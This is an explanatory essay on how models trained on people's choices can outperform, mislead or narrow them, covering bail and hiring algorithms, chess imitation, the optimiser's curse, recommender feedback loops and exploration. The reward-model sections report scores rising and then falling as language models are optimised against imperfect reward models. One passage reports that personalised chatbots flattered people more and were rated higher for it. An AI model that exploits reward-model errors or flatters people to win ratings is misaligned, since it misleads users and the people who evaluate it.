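Most of these studies are small, and the people making the judgments had no stake in them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is a much larger test, which analysed 554,689 bail decisions made by New York City judges from 2008 to 2013. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and state law requires the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court.

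The researchers trained two models on defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records. The imitation model predicted whether a judge would release the defendant. The outcome model predicted whether the defendant would fail to appear, which they call "crime" in the New York data. Neither model used race.

The outcome model showed that judges were releasing many people who were predictably likely to miss their court dates. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants.

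It is much harder to work out what would have happened if the model had made the decisions, because the data contain no outcomes for the 26.4% of defendants whom judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the tattoo, which the data don't record, indicates a high risk. The only young defendants with known outcomes would then be those without the tattoo. A model trained on them would underestimate the risk of releasing those who have it, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

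The researchers solved this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The researchers started with these released defendants, whose outcomes were all known. They then used a model to choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. This let them count failures to appear among those still released without guessing what any jailed person would have done.

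| Judges compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra defendants jailed | Reduction by the judges | Reduction by the imitation model | Reduction by the outcome model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second most lenient | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

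The imitation model beat the judges at every level of strictness, although its training data included no information about who failed to appear. On average, the judges' departures from its predictions made their decisions worse. This is surprising because judges can see a defendant's manner and clothing, which aren't in the model's data, and this extra information should improve their decisions if they use it well.

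The imitation model learned from many judges, so it could have succeeded by averaging their different opinions. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also did better than the stricter judges' actual decisions, so applying a single judge's rule consistently was enough to produce a gain.

In the table, imitation still achieves only between a third and a half of the outcome model's improvement over the judges. Achieving the rest required data on what defendants did.

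In a more ambitious simulation, the outcome model made every decision and could release people whom the judges had jailed. At the judges' own release rate of 73.6%, crime, measured as failures to appear, was 24.7% lower, which is the study's best-known figure. Alternatively, the model could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. An imitation model also beat the judges in this simulation, but by less.

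For this simulation, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They then tested a worst case in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The reduction fell from 24.7% to 14.4%. It stayed fairly large because most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are known.

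These are still simulations, and they assume that judges would follow every recommendation the model makes. They also depend on choosing the right outcome to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the outcome model would have reduced re-arrests for violent crime as well, and that the gain was nearly unchanged when they kept the shares of Black and Hispanic people in jail at the judges' levels. They chose bail partly because the law defines its purpose so narrowly, which isn't true of a choice like Nadia's lunch.

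### Chess players and the majority move

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that neural networks can similarly outperform the people they imitate. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue the written records of online chess games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models never received the rules of chess or a picture of the board, but the first two played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data.

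They did this only at a low temperature. Lowering the temperature, like raising b in the logit choice model, shifts probability towards the most likely move. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at this temperature can't outperform the best player if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. Its expected result is the average of the players' results.

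At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most common move, like a majority vote. Suppose a player facing ten possible moves chooses the best one 70% of the time and picks at random the other 30%. One in ten random picks is also the best move, so the player finds it 73% of the time. A model trained on enough of this player's games plays it every time.

The vote can also combine different strengths. One player might be perfect in openings but move at random in endgames, and another might be the reverse. If every position has ten legal moves, the best move gets 55% of their combined choices and each other move gets 5%. The low-temperature model therefore plays both phases perfectly, while each player finds the best move in only 55% of positions overall.

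The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it imitated. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in the data, since a vote helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. They also found that the successful models' gains came mostly from a small share of positions, where a weak player might blunder and lose the game.

The study tests what imitation can do alone. Developers now usually train language models further by rewarding good results, so if a later model outperforms people, averaging may not be the reason.

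Chess players also share one goal, to win, whereas shoppers want different things. A majority vote among customers would remove some of their individual mistakes, but also their individual tastes. Only the result for a single noisy player applies directly to Nadia's own record.

### Repeated mistakes

All these gains come from removing random error. The copy keeps systematic errors, which a person repeats in the same direction. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too. In Goldberg's data, averaging 29 clinicians removed most of their inconsistency. But their combined accuracy was 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the regression fitted to the diagnoses, and adding more clinicians with the same misconceptions would not have closed the gap.

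Removing random error can make a systematic error more frequent. Suppose 40% of chess players fall for a trap in some position, 30% find the best move, and the rest choose various other moves. A model that always plays the most common move will fall for the trap every time. Similarly, suppose Nadia wrongly believes that anything labelled "light" will keep her alert, and orders the light option on 70% of the days when it is available. An app that always recommends her most likely order will recommend the light option on every one of those days. Her orders alone seldom show which of her habits are mistakes, so the app can't simply make an exception for this one.

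Consistency also doesn't add better options to the list. The clinicians' models placed patients between two diagnoses, the bail models chose between release and jail, and Nadia's app ranks the burger, the rice bowl and the salad. If the best lunch near her office is a soup that the app has never listed, the app will still recommend the burger, even after removing every slip from her choices.

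## What happens when an option is unlike anything in the record

Suppose a lentil soup finally appears on Nadia's app. It costs $7 and scores 7 for healthiness, and nobody has ordered it yet. The app must decide whether to list it above the burger, but none of her 200 orders includes soup. Her record therefore has poor coverage of this option. Coverage is the extent to which a choice record contains options like the one being recommended.

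### Scoring a dish that nobody has ordered

The simplest models score a dish by its identity, using a number or list of numbers learned from who ordered it and how often. This assumes only that the burger Nadia liked last month is still the same burger. However, a dish nobody has ordered has no learned numbers, so the app has to leave it out or give it an arbitrary starting score. A dish that is new to Nadia but popular with other people is much easier to score, because the app can look at what customers with similar histories thought of it.

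The app could instead score the soup by its similarity to Nadia's past orders. Typically, a language model turns each dish's description into a list of numbers, and the app checks how closely the soup's list matches those of dishes she has bought. This assumes that she will like dishes about equally if their descriptions are alike. A bean burger would get a high score because its description is so similar to a beef burger's, even if she likes burgers for the beef. If the app uses the closest match, an exact copy of something she already orders gets the highest possible score, so the soup can never score higher than the burger.

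Weighting features can lead to that conclusion. The formula fitted to Nadia's orders gives the soup a utility of 2.7 + 0.1 × 7 − 0.25 × 7 = 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the burger, and predicts that she would choose the soup 66% of the time. The prediction assumes that she trades price against healthiness in the same way for soups as for burgers, and that nothing else about soup matters to her. If she hates eating soup at her desk, the score is wrong, and no one could detect the error from her burger orders.

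The last method is to give a language model Nadia's order history and a description of the soup. Its training text contains a lot about soup and the people who like it, so the model can use details that the two features miss. Its prediction then depends on Nadia resembling the people in that text. Digital twins stayed close to the typical answer even with 500 of a person's own answers in the prompt, so the prediction may mostly reflect what people in general think of lentil soup.

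Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, tested whether weighted features could predict choices among options that were new to everyone. They invented 32 films, each with a positive or negative tone, a historical or futuristic setting, and a romance or action plot. They fitted a logit choice model to each person's choices among 16 of the films, then used it to predict that person's choices among the other 16. It was right 54% of the time in one group and 61% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second group, people who had watched someone else's choices predicted that person's later ones about as well as the model did (57% against 59%). The model learned something that carried over to new films, but the three features explain only a little of why someone prefers one film to another.

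Polignano, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision4Rec*, compared how well text similarity and a language model predicted real purchases. A recommender scored higher the closer it placed a customer's next purchase to the top of its list. For an Amazon catalogue of industrial and scientific supplies, they ranked products without any data on what other customers had bought. Text similarity achieved 54% of the score of a recommender trained on the shop's purchase logs. The language model, which the team had trained on choices from other catalogues, achieved between 68% and 71%.

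Both methods did far worse on films, scoring 74% to 86% below the best trained recommender. Adding plot summaries and cast lists didn't help, but adding data on other customers' choices did. With purchase logs but no recommender trained on them, the decision model roughly matched the trained recommender on supplies and scored 16% to 19% below the best one on films. So other people's choices contain a lot of information that descriptions lack, and no such information exists for a dish that nobody has ordered.

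### When price and healthiness always move together

Weighted features can also fail when every feature of the new dish is familiar. The app could learn separate weights for price and healthiness only because the two sometimes varied independently in Nadia's orders. Suppose instead that healthier dishes had always cost more. Healthiness (h) and price (p) are each scaled from 0 to 1, where h = 1 is the healthiest dish on the app and p = 1 is the most expensive, and h = p for every dish she has been shown.

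Her utility for a dish is then

u = w_h × h + w_p × p = (w_h + w_p) × h

where w_h and w_p are the weights on healthiness and price. Only their sum affects the predictions, so only their sum can be learned. Say it comes out as −0.5, meaning that she tends to avoid the dishes that are both healthy and expensive. Many pairs of weights add up to −0.5:

| Dish | h | p | Weights +1 and −1.5 | Weights −0.5 and 0 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
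| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap and unhealthy (in the record) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average on both (in the record) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Expensive and healthy (in the record) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cheap and healthy (new) | 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The first pair implies that Nadia loves healthy food but dislikes high prices, and the second that she dislikes healthy food and doesn't care about price. Both pairs fit her orders equally well, but the first predicts that she would choose the new dish over the cheap, unhealthy one 73% of the time, while the second predicts 38%.

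More orders of the same kind won't settle this, and the usual check of setting some orders aside and predicting them won't either, because both pairs make identical predictions for every menu in the record. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that when language models are trained on people's preferences, accurate predictions for the options in the training data don't guarantee good results once a system starts to favour different options.

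In practice, the app would still produce a single score. Many fitting programs add a small penalty for large weights, which selects the pair in the last column from all those that add up to −0.5. The app would then give the cheap, healthy dish a score of −0.25 and a 44% chance. That figure comes from the penalty, although it looks like an estimate of Nadia's taste. The app could also pool data from other customers. If price and healthiness varied independently on their menus, it could use their typical trade-off, but the new dish's score would then depend on their tastes rather than hers.

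Features are rarely perfectly correlated, but strong correlation causes nearly as much trouble. In an ordinary regression with two features correlated at 0.95, estimating each weight to a given precision takes about ten times as much data as it would if the features were uncorrelated. A week of half-price salads would improve the app's estimates more than another year of ordinary menus.

The example also shows why checking coverage one feature at a time isn't enough. Nadia has seen plenty of healthy dishes and plenty of cheap ones, but none that were both. This gap is a problem because such a dish is the sort of improvement a recommender should find.

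### The optimiser's curse

Even if the app's scores for new dishes contain only random error and are right on average, the score of the dish it recommends tends to be too high, because picking the highest score favours dishes that the app has overestimated.

Suppose 100 new dishes arrive, each worth exactly 0.5 to Nadia, the same as the salad. The app's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. Since the dishes are equally good, the app gives the highest score to the dish with the largest error in its favour. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the top dish scores about 3.0. The app would then predict that Nadia chooses that dish over the burger 88% of the time, when the true figure is 38%.

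Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, an analyst compares three options with a true value of zero, and the one that looks best falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper's figures, the average shortfall is 0.54 when each option is one standard deviation better than the next, and 0.21 when the gap is two. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

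*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for equally good options:

average overestimate = σ × m_N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. m_N is about 1.5 for ten dishes, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that m_N never exceeds the square root of 2 log N, which grows very slowly. The size of the errors therefore matters more than the number of dishes. Going from 100 dishes to 10,000 raises the overestimate by about half, while doubling σ doubles it.

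The model's errors are largest for options that have few similar choices in the record. If an app searches a menu of familiar and unfamiliar dishes for the ones with the highest predicted ratings, the unfamiliar ones will be overrepresented at the top even if they are no better, because the model overestimates some of them by a wide margin.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian methods, which pull each score towards the average according to how unreliable it is. Suppose the true values of dishes vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The correction then divides each score by 1 + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the score's error. A familiar dish with a score of 1.5 and a σ of 0.3 drops to 1.38, while an unfamiliar dish with a score of 2.0 and a σ of 1.5 drops to 0.62, so the familiar dish now ranks higher. But the correction requires estimating how large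 the app's errors are for dishes it has no data on, which is hard.

An accurate model doesn't solve the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the task of matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no method of matching could do better than random assignment. A standard approach, which uses a predictive model to choose the matches and to estimate their benefits, still reported a gain in employment of about 60%. Bastani and colleagues show that such false gains can appear even when a model is accurate and stable on past data. Small biases in sparsely covered regions have little effect on average accuracy, but an optimiser looking for high scores will find them. (This doesn't mean that real matching programmes don't work. A team behind one of them has since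 established gains using a method that avoids the problem.)

### Measurements in reward models

The effect has been easiest to study in reward models, which work much like Nadia's app. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses to give higher scores to the kind of response people prefer. A system can then generate N responses to a question and return the one with the highest score. On maths or coding questions, researchers can check whether that response is correct.

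Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, did this for 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each question. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the coding task. On that task, one reward model was most accurate when it chose between two responses, and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when it chose from 32. Three others lowered accuracy even when choosing between two, and their top choice out of 32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 points less accurate than a random choice.

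The optimiser's curse almost always inflates the score of the top-scoring option, but that option is usually still better than a random one. Gui and colleagues work out the conditions under which it becomes worse. If a dish gets an extremely high score, either the dish is very good or the error in its score is very large. When errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are so rare that an extreme score remains good evidence of quality, and searching more options keeps helping. If huge errors are more common, an extreme score eventually becomes almost useless as evidence of quality, and the top-scoring option becomes no better than a random one. It can become worse than random if the errors are largest for bad options.

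Data-entry mistakes are a common source of large errors. If a restaurant enters a $12 salad's healthiness as 80 instead of 8, Nadia's formula gives the salad a utility of 7.7, which ranks it above every correctly entered dish on the app. An app that compares three dishes probably won't include the salad, but one that searches the whole city will always find it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small example in which the most overrated option is both rare and bad. The average true quality starts at 0.31. Picking the top-scoring option from larger and larger sets first raises it to about 0.68, because the scores are mostly informative. Then the overrated option starts to appear in nearly every set, and quality falls towards 0.10. In a variant where the most overrated option is common, quality falls from the beginning.

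### Going past the best example

A model can still go beyond its examples when the record also shows which ones are better.

The classic demonstration is T-REX, a method Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) presented in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They ranked recordings of mediocre play in Atari video games from worst to best. A neural network then learned to score what happened on the screen so that better recordings got higher totals, using the logit formula with two recordings as the options. A new player trained to maximise this learned score often achieved more than twice the game score of the best recording. Copying the recordings would have reproduced mediocre play, but the network learned from the ranking what distinguished better play from worse, so the new player could improve beyond the best recording.

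Nadia's record also contains rankings, because the app logged the dishes she passed over. These rankings let the formula give the soup a higher utility than the burger.

The method assumes that a trend in someone's preferences continues beyond the record. Suppose Nadia has tried curries with one, two and three chillies and preferred each to the one before. Her utility might be the number of chillies, s. It could equally be s − s²/8, which also rises from one to three but peaks at four. Both formulas favour a curry with four chillies over one with three, but the first gives ten chillies a utility of 10 and the second gives −2.5. A short step beyond the record is therefore safer than a long one, though even a short step could fail, since her utility might peak at three. Video games suit T-REX well because a higher score is always better, so the trend continues.

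Later work on language models found the same pattern of improvement followed by decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, by Gao and colleagues in 2023. They used one reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the true reward at every step. They then optimised language models against other reward models that approximated the first. As a language model moved further from its starting point, its true reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance and then fell.

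The obvious remedy is to stop early or stay close to familiar options. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind, in which the system returns an ordinary response from those that score above a threshold, rather than the highest-scoring one. A lunch app could do the same by setting a minimum score and then picking each dish that meets it about as often as Nadia would.

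However, the more the app lowers its estimates for unfamiliar dishes, the more often it will recommend the burger, passing over very good soups as well as overrated ones. The existing record isn't enough to tell them apart, so the app has to make some bad recommendations, miss some good ones or collect new data.

### Personalised language models in unfamiliar domains

Language models could in principle generalise further than a formula with two features, because they can infer the reason behind a preference and apply it elsewhere. Someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics, for instance, may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) test such inferences in *Towards Natural Personalization*, using 100 invented users with long chat histories. Each user has ten preferences that come up in the chats and three more that never come up but follow from those ten.

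All seven models did worse on the preferences they had to infer than on the original ones. A simple reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped a lot. With it, five models did better on inferred preferences than they had on the original ones without it, so part of the problem was that they weren't using the information in the history. The two GPT-5 models also improved but did not close the gap.

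The relevant part of a history is also hard to find. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models five of an invented user's preferences from other domains and had them answer a multiple-choice question about a new domain. On an existing set of questions, accuracy was 46% with no history, 67.5% with a mixture of preferences, and 82.5% with preferences that reflected the same personality trait as the correct answer.

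The last figure overstates what a real app could achieve, because the researchers selected those preferences using trait labels that the app wouldn't have. They also wrote a harder set of questions, on which a small model got 26% right with no history, 29% with a mixture of preferences and 63% with preferences that had matching traits. When software had to find the relevant preferences without labels, accuracy was 30% with a standard search tool and 43% with one trained to look for shared traits, compared with 25% for guessing. Even these results may be too optimistic for real people, because the team wrote the questions around personality traits, and Nadia's taste in lunch might not follow from her personality.

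Training can reduce the loss of performance in a new domain. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a method that cuts the drop in win rate by 47.9%, to 5.98 points, across five domains absent from training. The type of record also matters. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) found that personalising a chatbot with a summary of someone's news clicks brought only modest gains, because clicks reveal little about why a person chose something.

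The best test with real people is Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026). Two years after collecting people's ratings of chatbot responses, the researchers brought back 530 of them to try four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. The versions were the original model, the model with a description of the person in its prompt, one fine-tuned on that person's own ratings, and one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. Three of the conversation topics came from the first study, and the fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new.

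People picked the individually tuned model's opening response 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. The advantage of fine-tuning did not differ significantly on the new topic. Most of this advantage did not depend on knowing the individual. On a 0–100 scale, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the individually tuned model 5.8 points above it, so tuning on each person's own ratings added only about 1.5 points.

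The traits that carried over to the new topic may therefore have been mostly ones that many people reward. The fine-tuned models wrote longer and more specific answers, flattered people more, and acted more like a friend. People gave higher ratings to answers with each of these traits.

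## How recommendations shape the record they learn from

The examples so far have used a fixed record of Nadia's choices. In a working app, the record grows every day, and the app influences what goes into it. The app puts the dish it expects her to order at the top of the screen, she picks from what she sees, and the developer retrains the model on the result. A mistake in the model can therefore prevent the app from collecting the data that would correct it.

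### How a good dish disappears

Suppose the app features one dish a day, and Nadia either orders it or scrolls past. She has ordered the burger 62 of the 100 times it was featured, so the app estimates her chance of ordering it at 62%. For the new lentil soup, the app starts with an estimate of 66%, based on price and healthiness, and gives that estimate as much weight as two real showings. She would actually order the soup on 75% of the days she saw it.

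The soup has the higher estimate, so the app features it. That day Nadia happens to want something else and scrolls past. The new estimate for the soup is

(2 × 0.66 + 0) / 3 = 0.44

The burger goes back to the top and stays there. The app never features the soup again, so it gets no more data on the soup, and the estimate would stay at 44% even if the developer retrained the model every night for a year.

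There is a 44% chance that the app drops the soup, Nadia's best option, within two days. She has a 25% chance of rejecting it on the first day, which is enough for the app to drop it. If she orders it on the first day and rejects it on the second, the app's estimate for the soup falls to 58%, which is also below the burger's.

If the app instead overrates a bad dish, it features the dish, Nadia rejects it, and the estimate falls. The loop therefore tends to remove overestimates and preserve underestimates. The usual accuracy check won't reveal these underestimates, because a model that predicts burgers will score very well on a record full of burgers.

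### Evidence on whether choices narrow

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the loop in communities of 100 users. Ten new items arrived each round. Every user then picked one item they hadn't picked before, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was on their list of recommendations. One recommender ranked items by popularity, another by their attributes, a third by what a user's friends had picked, and a fourth by patterns in everyone's choices. The researchers compared these four with a random ranking and with an ideal recommender that knew the true value of every item to every user.

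In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they trained it after ten rounds and then after each of the remaining 90. They then paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their picks overlapped. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should often like the same things. The researchers therefore compared the overlap with that under the ideal recommender.

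With a single round of training, users became slightly too similar to each other, then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more similar than the ideal recommender did, and this excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal tended to be those whose picks had become too similar to their neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may be harmed most, because a simple model describes them badly.

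On average, the simulated users already knew about 98% of an item's value to them. The recommenders could therefore give them little new information and influenced them mainly through the order of the list. Real recommenders can also help people discover things, which this set-up largely leaves out.

Later studies show why it helps to distinguish people becoming more like each other from each person's own range shrinking. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a field experiment on Spotify. Personalised podcast recommendations reduced the diversity of the average person's listening by 11.51%, but they also made people's listening less alike, increasing diversity across all listeners by 5.96%.

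In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of monthly recommender retraining, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. They varied how often simulated users chose from the recommendations rather than on their own. On the Amazon data, heavier reliance on recommendations generally concentrated purchases on fewer items, and with three of the eight recommenders it more than doubled the overlap between users. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%.

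The same study found that each person's consumption became less diverse over time with every recommender. This revises the conclusion of the group's earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), that the loop increases individual diversity. But the decline appeared at every level of reliance on recommendations tested, including zero. When simulated people chose for themselves, 40% of the options they considered were the ones they had already chosen most often. At least part of the decline therefore comes from the simulation making people repeat their choices, so it is weak evidence against recommenders.

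The strongest evidence against a general narrowing comes from Netflix. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with about 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements reduced the concentration of viewing on the biggest hits by 1.2%, on a standard index, and increased the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Moderately popular titles gained most of the shifted viewing, and the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost none.

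Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to match someone with anything else. A better recommender needs less data, so it does this less often. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, using a choice model fitted to data from two million Netflix users. They estimate that ranking titles by popularity would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse.

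The 2025 experiment, whose researchers all worked at Netflix, compared a good recommender with a slightly better one. Earlier recommendations had shaped both groups' viewing histories, so the result can't show what years of such feedback had already done. It does show that better prediction doesn't inevitably lead to sameness. The Spotify result is more worrying for Nadia, because her app could help her avoid everyone else's favourite dish while still showing her a shrinking set of her own favourites.

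### Agents that choose for people

A person who receives a recommendation still makes the final choice. When a language-model agent chooses for them, the record directly reflects the agent's preferences. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested how this affects people's choices.

The first study used the Facebook profiles of 1,000 Americans. For each person, GPT-4o chose between pairs of pages that the person already followed. A generic version had no information about the person, while a personalised version was given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile based on their posts. Both versions favoured popular pages compared with random choice, but the generic version's bias was more than 2.5 times as large as the personalised version's. However, the personalised version reduced the range of topics more.

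In the second study, 348 people each chose between 10 and 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. Generic agents, choosing from the same lists, picked items that were far more popular than the people's choices. Personalised agents, which had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, picked items that were less popular than the people's choices. Their choices covered about as many genres as the people's did, but had more similar descriptions. Generic agents chose a more varied set than people on both measures.

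Personalisation therefore partly reversed the pull towards popular options in the first study and more than reversed it in the second, but in both it reduced at least one kind of variety within a person's own choices. The losses were larger when agents picked one item at a time instead of the whole set, and when they worked from the person's earlier choices of the same kind of item, both of which Nadia's lunch agent would do.

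These experiments cover only one pass through the feedback loop, because nobody retrained the agents on their own choices. They also measured how popular and varied the choices were, which is weak evidence of whether people would have enjoyed them. A narrower set of films could be better for someone who keeps starting films they dislike.

### A bonus for uncertainty

The app lost Nadia's soup because it treated 44% based on almost no evidence in the same way as 62% based on 100 showings. Exploration means recommending an option partly to learn how good it is. One common method, the upper-confidence rule, scores each option by its estimated value plus a bonus that grows with uncertainty. A simple version for Nadia's app is

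score = p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the estimated chance that she orders the dish and n is the number of showings behind the estimate, including the two that the initial guess counts for. The second term is roughly the distance from the estimate to the top of a 95% confidence interval.

| Dish | Estimate | Showings | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burger | 0.62 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
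| Soup after one rejection | 0.44 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Soup after two rejections | 0.33 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Soup after three rejections | 0.26 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

After the unlucky first day, the app now features the soup again. If Nadia keeps rejecting it, it falls below the burger only after the third rejection, and a dish she orders 75% of the time has just a 1.6% chance of starting that badly. Even then the app hasn't ruled it out for good. As evidence on the burger accumulates, its score sinks towards 0.62, so the soup would eventually get another chance, though only after nearly 900 more burgers. (Many versions of the rule let the bonus for neglected options grow over time, which shortens the wait.)

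The rule assumes that Nadia's taste for soup stays the same while the app learns about it. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a theoretical model by Samsun Knight in which people learn to like a style of music or film through exposure, then tire of it if they get too much. In the model, a recommender that treats familiarity as a sign of quality eventually stops trying anything new. Moderately inaccurate recommendations gave the simulated users more enjoyment in the long run, because the errors exposed them to unfamiliar styles and gave them a rest from their favourites. Knight has not tested this on real audiences, and doing so could take years. If the model is right, an upper-confidence rule could also stop recommending an acquired taste too early, because the first few rejections would reflect a real but temporary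 dislike.

### Exploration in hiring

The most detailed comparison of imitation, prediction and exploration comes from recruitment. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters read each application and rejected about 95% without an interview, yet only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

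The researchers built three models from applicants' education, work history and demographics. The first was an outcome model that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They trained it on the 2,617 people the company had interviewed before 2018, then had it select from the 39,947 who applied afterwards, updating it after every 100 applicants. The second, an exploring model, started from the same predictions and added an uncertainty bonus:

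score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of an applicant's features, x̄ is the average applicant's list, and V measures how much the features vary in the training data. The square root is large for people whose combinations of features are rare in the training data.

The third was an imitation model, trained to predict which applicants recruiters would interview. Given one applicant whom recruiters had interviewed and one whom they had rejected, it ranked the interviewed one higher 77% of the time. The outcome model was right 64% of the time on the corresponding test for hiring. But among the people who got interviews, those the imitation model scored highly were no more likely to be hired, and possibly slightly less likely.

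In the bail study, an imitation model improved on the judges because their rule was useful and they applied it inconsistently. Here the recruiters' rule seems to have contained little useful information about who would be hired, so applying it more consistently would have achieved little. The two models trained on outcomes did much better:

| Who selects | Share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Women interviewees |
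| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Outcome model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Compared with the recruiters' choices, the outcome model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it, although neither had a diversity target. The exploring model gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them in the training data. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from this model, the share of interviews fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the predicted hiring rate fell only slightly.

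### Estimating outcomes for rejected applicants

The 32% and 27% are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the algorithms would have selected. Li and colleagues addressed this problem in three ways, each with a different weakness.

They first looked only at interviewed applicants, whose outcomes they knew. They had the outcome model and the imitation model each select the top quarter, half or three-quarters of this group. Among applicants selected by only one model, the company had hired between 17% and 20% of the outcome model's choices and between 5% and 8% of the imitation model's. This comparison doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, but it could be unfair to recruiters, whose main contribution might be to reject hopeless applicants before the interview.

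The main figures come from inverse propensity weighting, which gives extra weight to interviewed people who resemble applicants that recruiters usually reject. The method fails if recruiters reject people for good reasons that are missing from the data. That is less likely here than in most settings, because recruiters never met the applicants and worked from a standard online form. But recruiters did see some details that the researchers had simplified, such as the name of a university, which the data recorded only as a rank.

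To check for such hidden reasons, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, much as the bail study compared judges. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so if recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, applicants who got past a strict recruiter should have been hired more often than those who got past a lenient one, but they weren't. Li and colleagues then examined borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. Those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. This is good evidence that following the algorithms in close cases would help, but weaker evidence about applicants whom every recruiter would reject.

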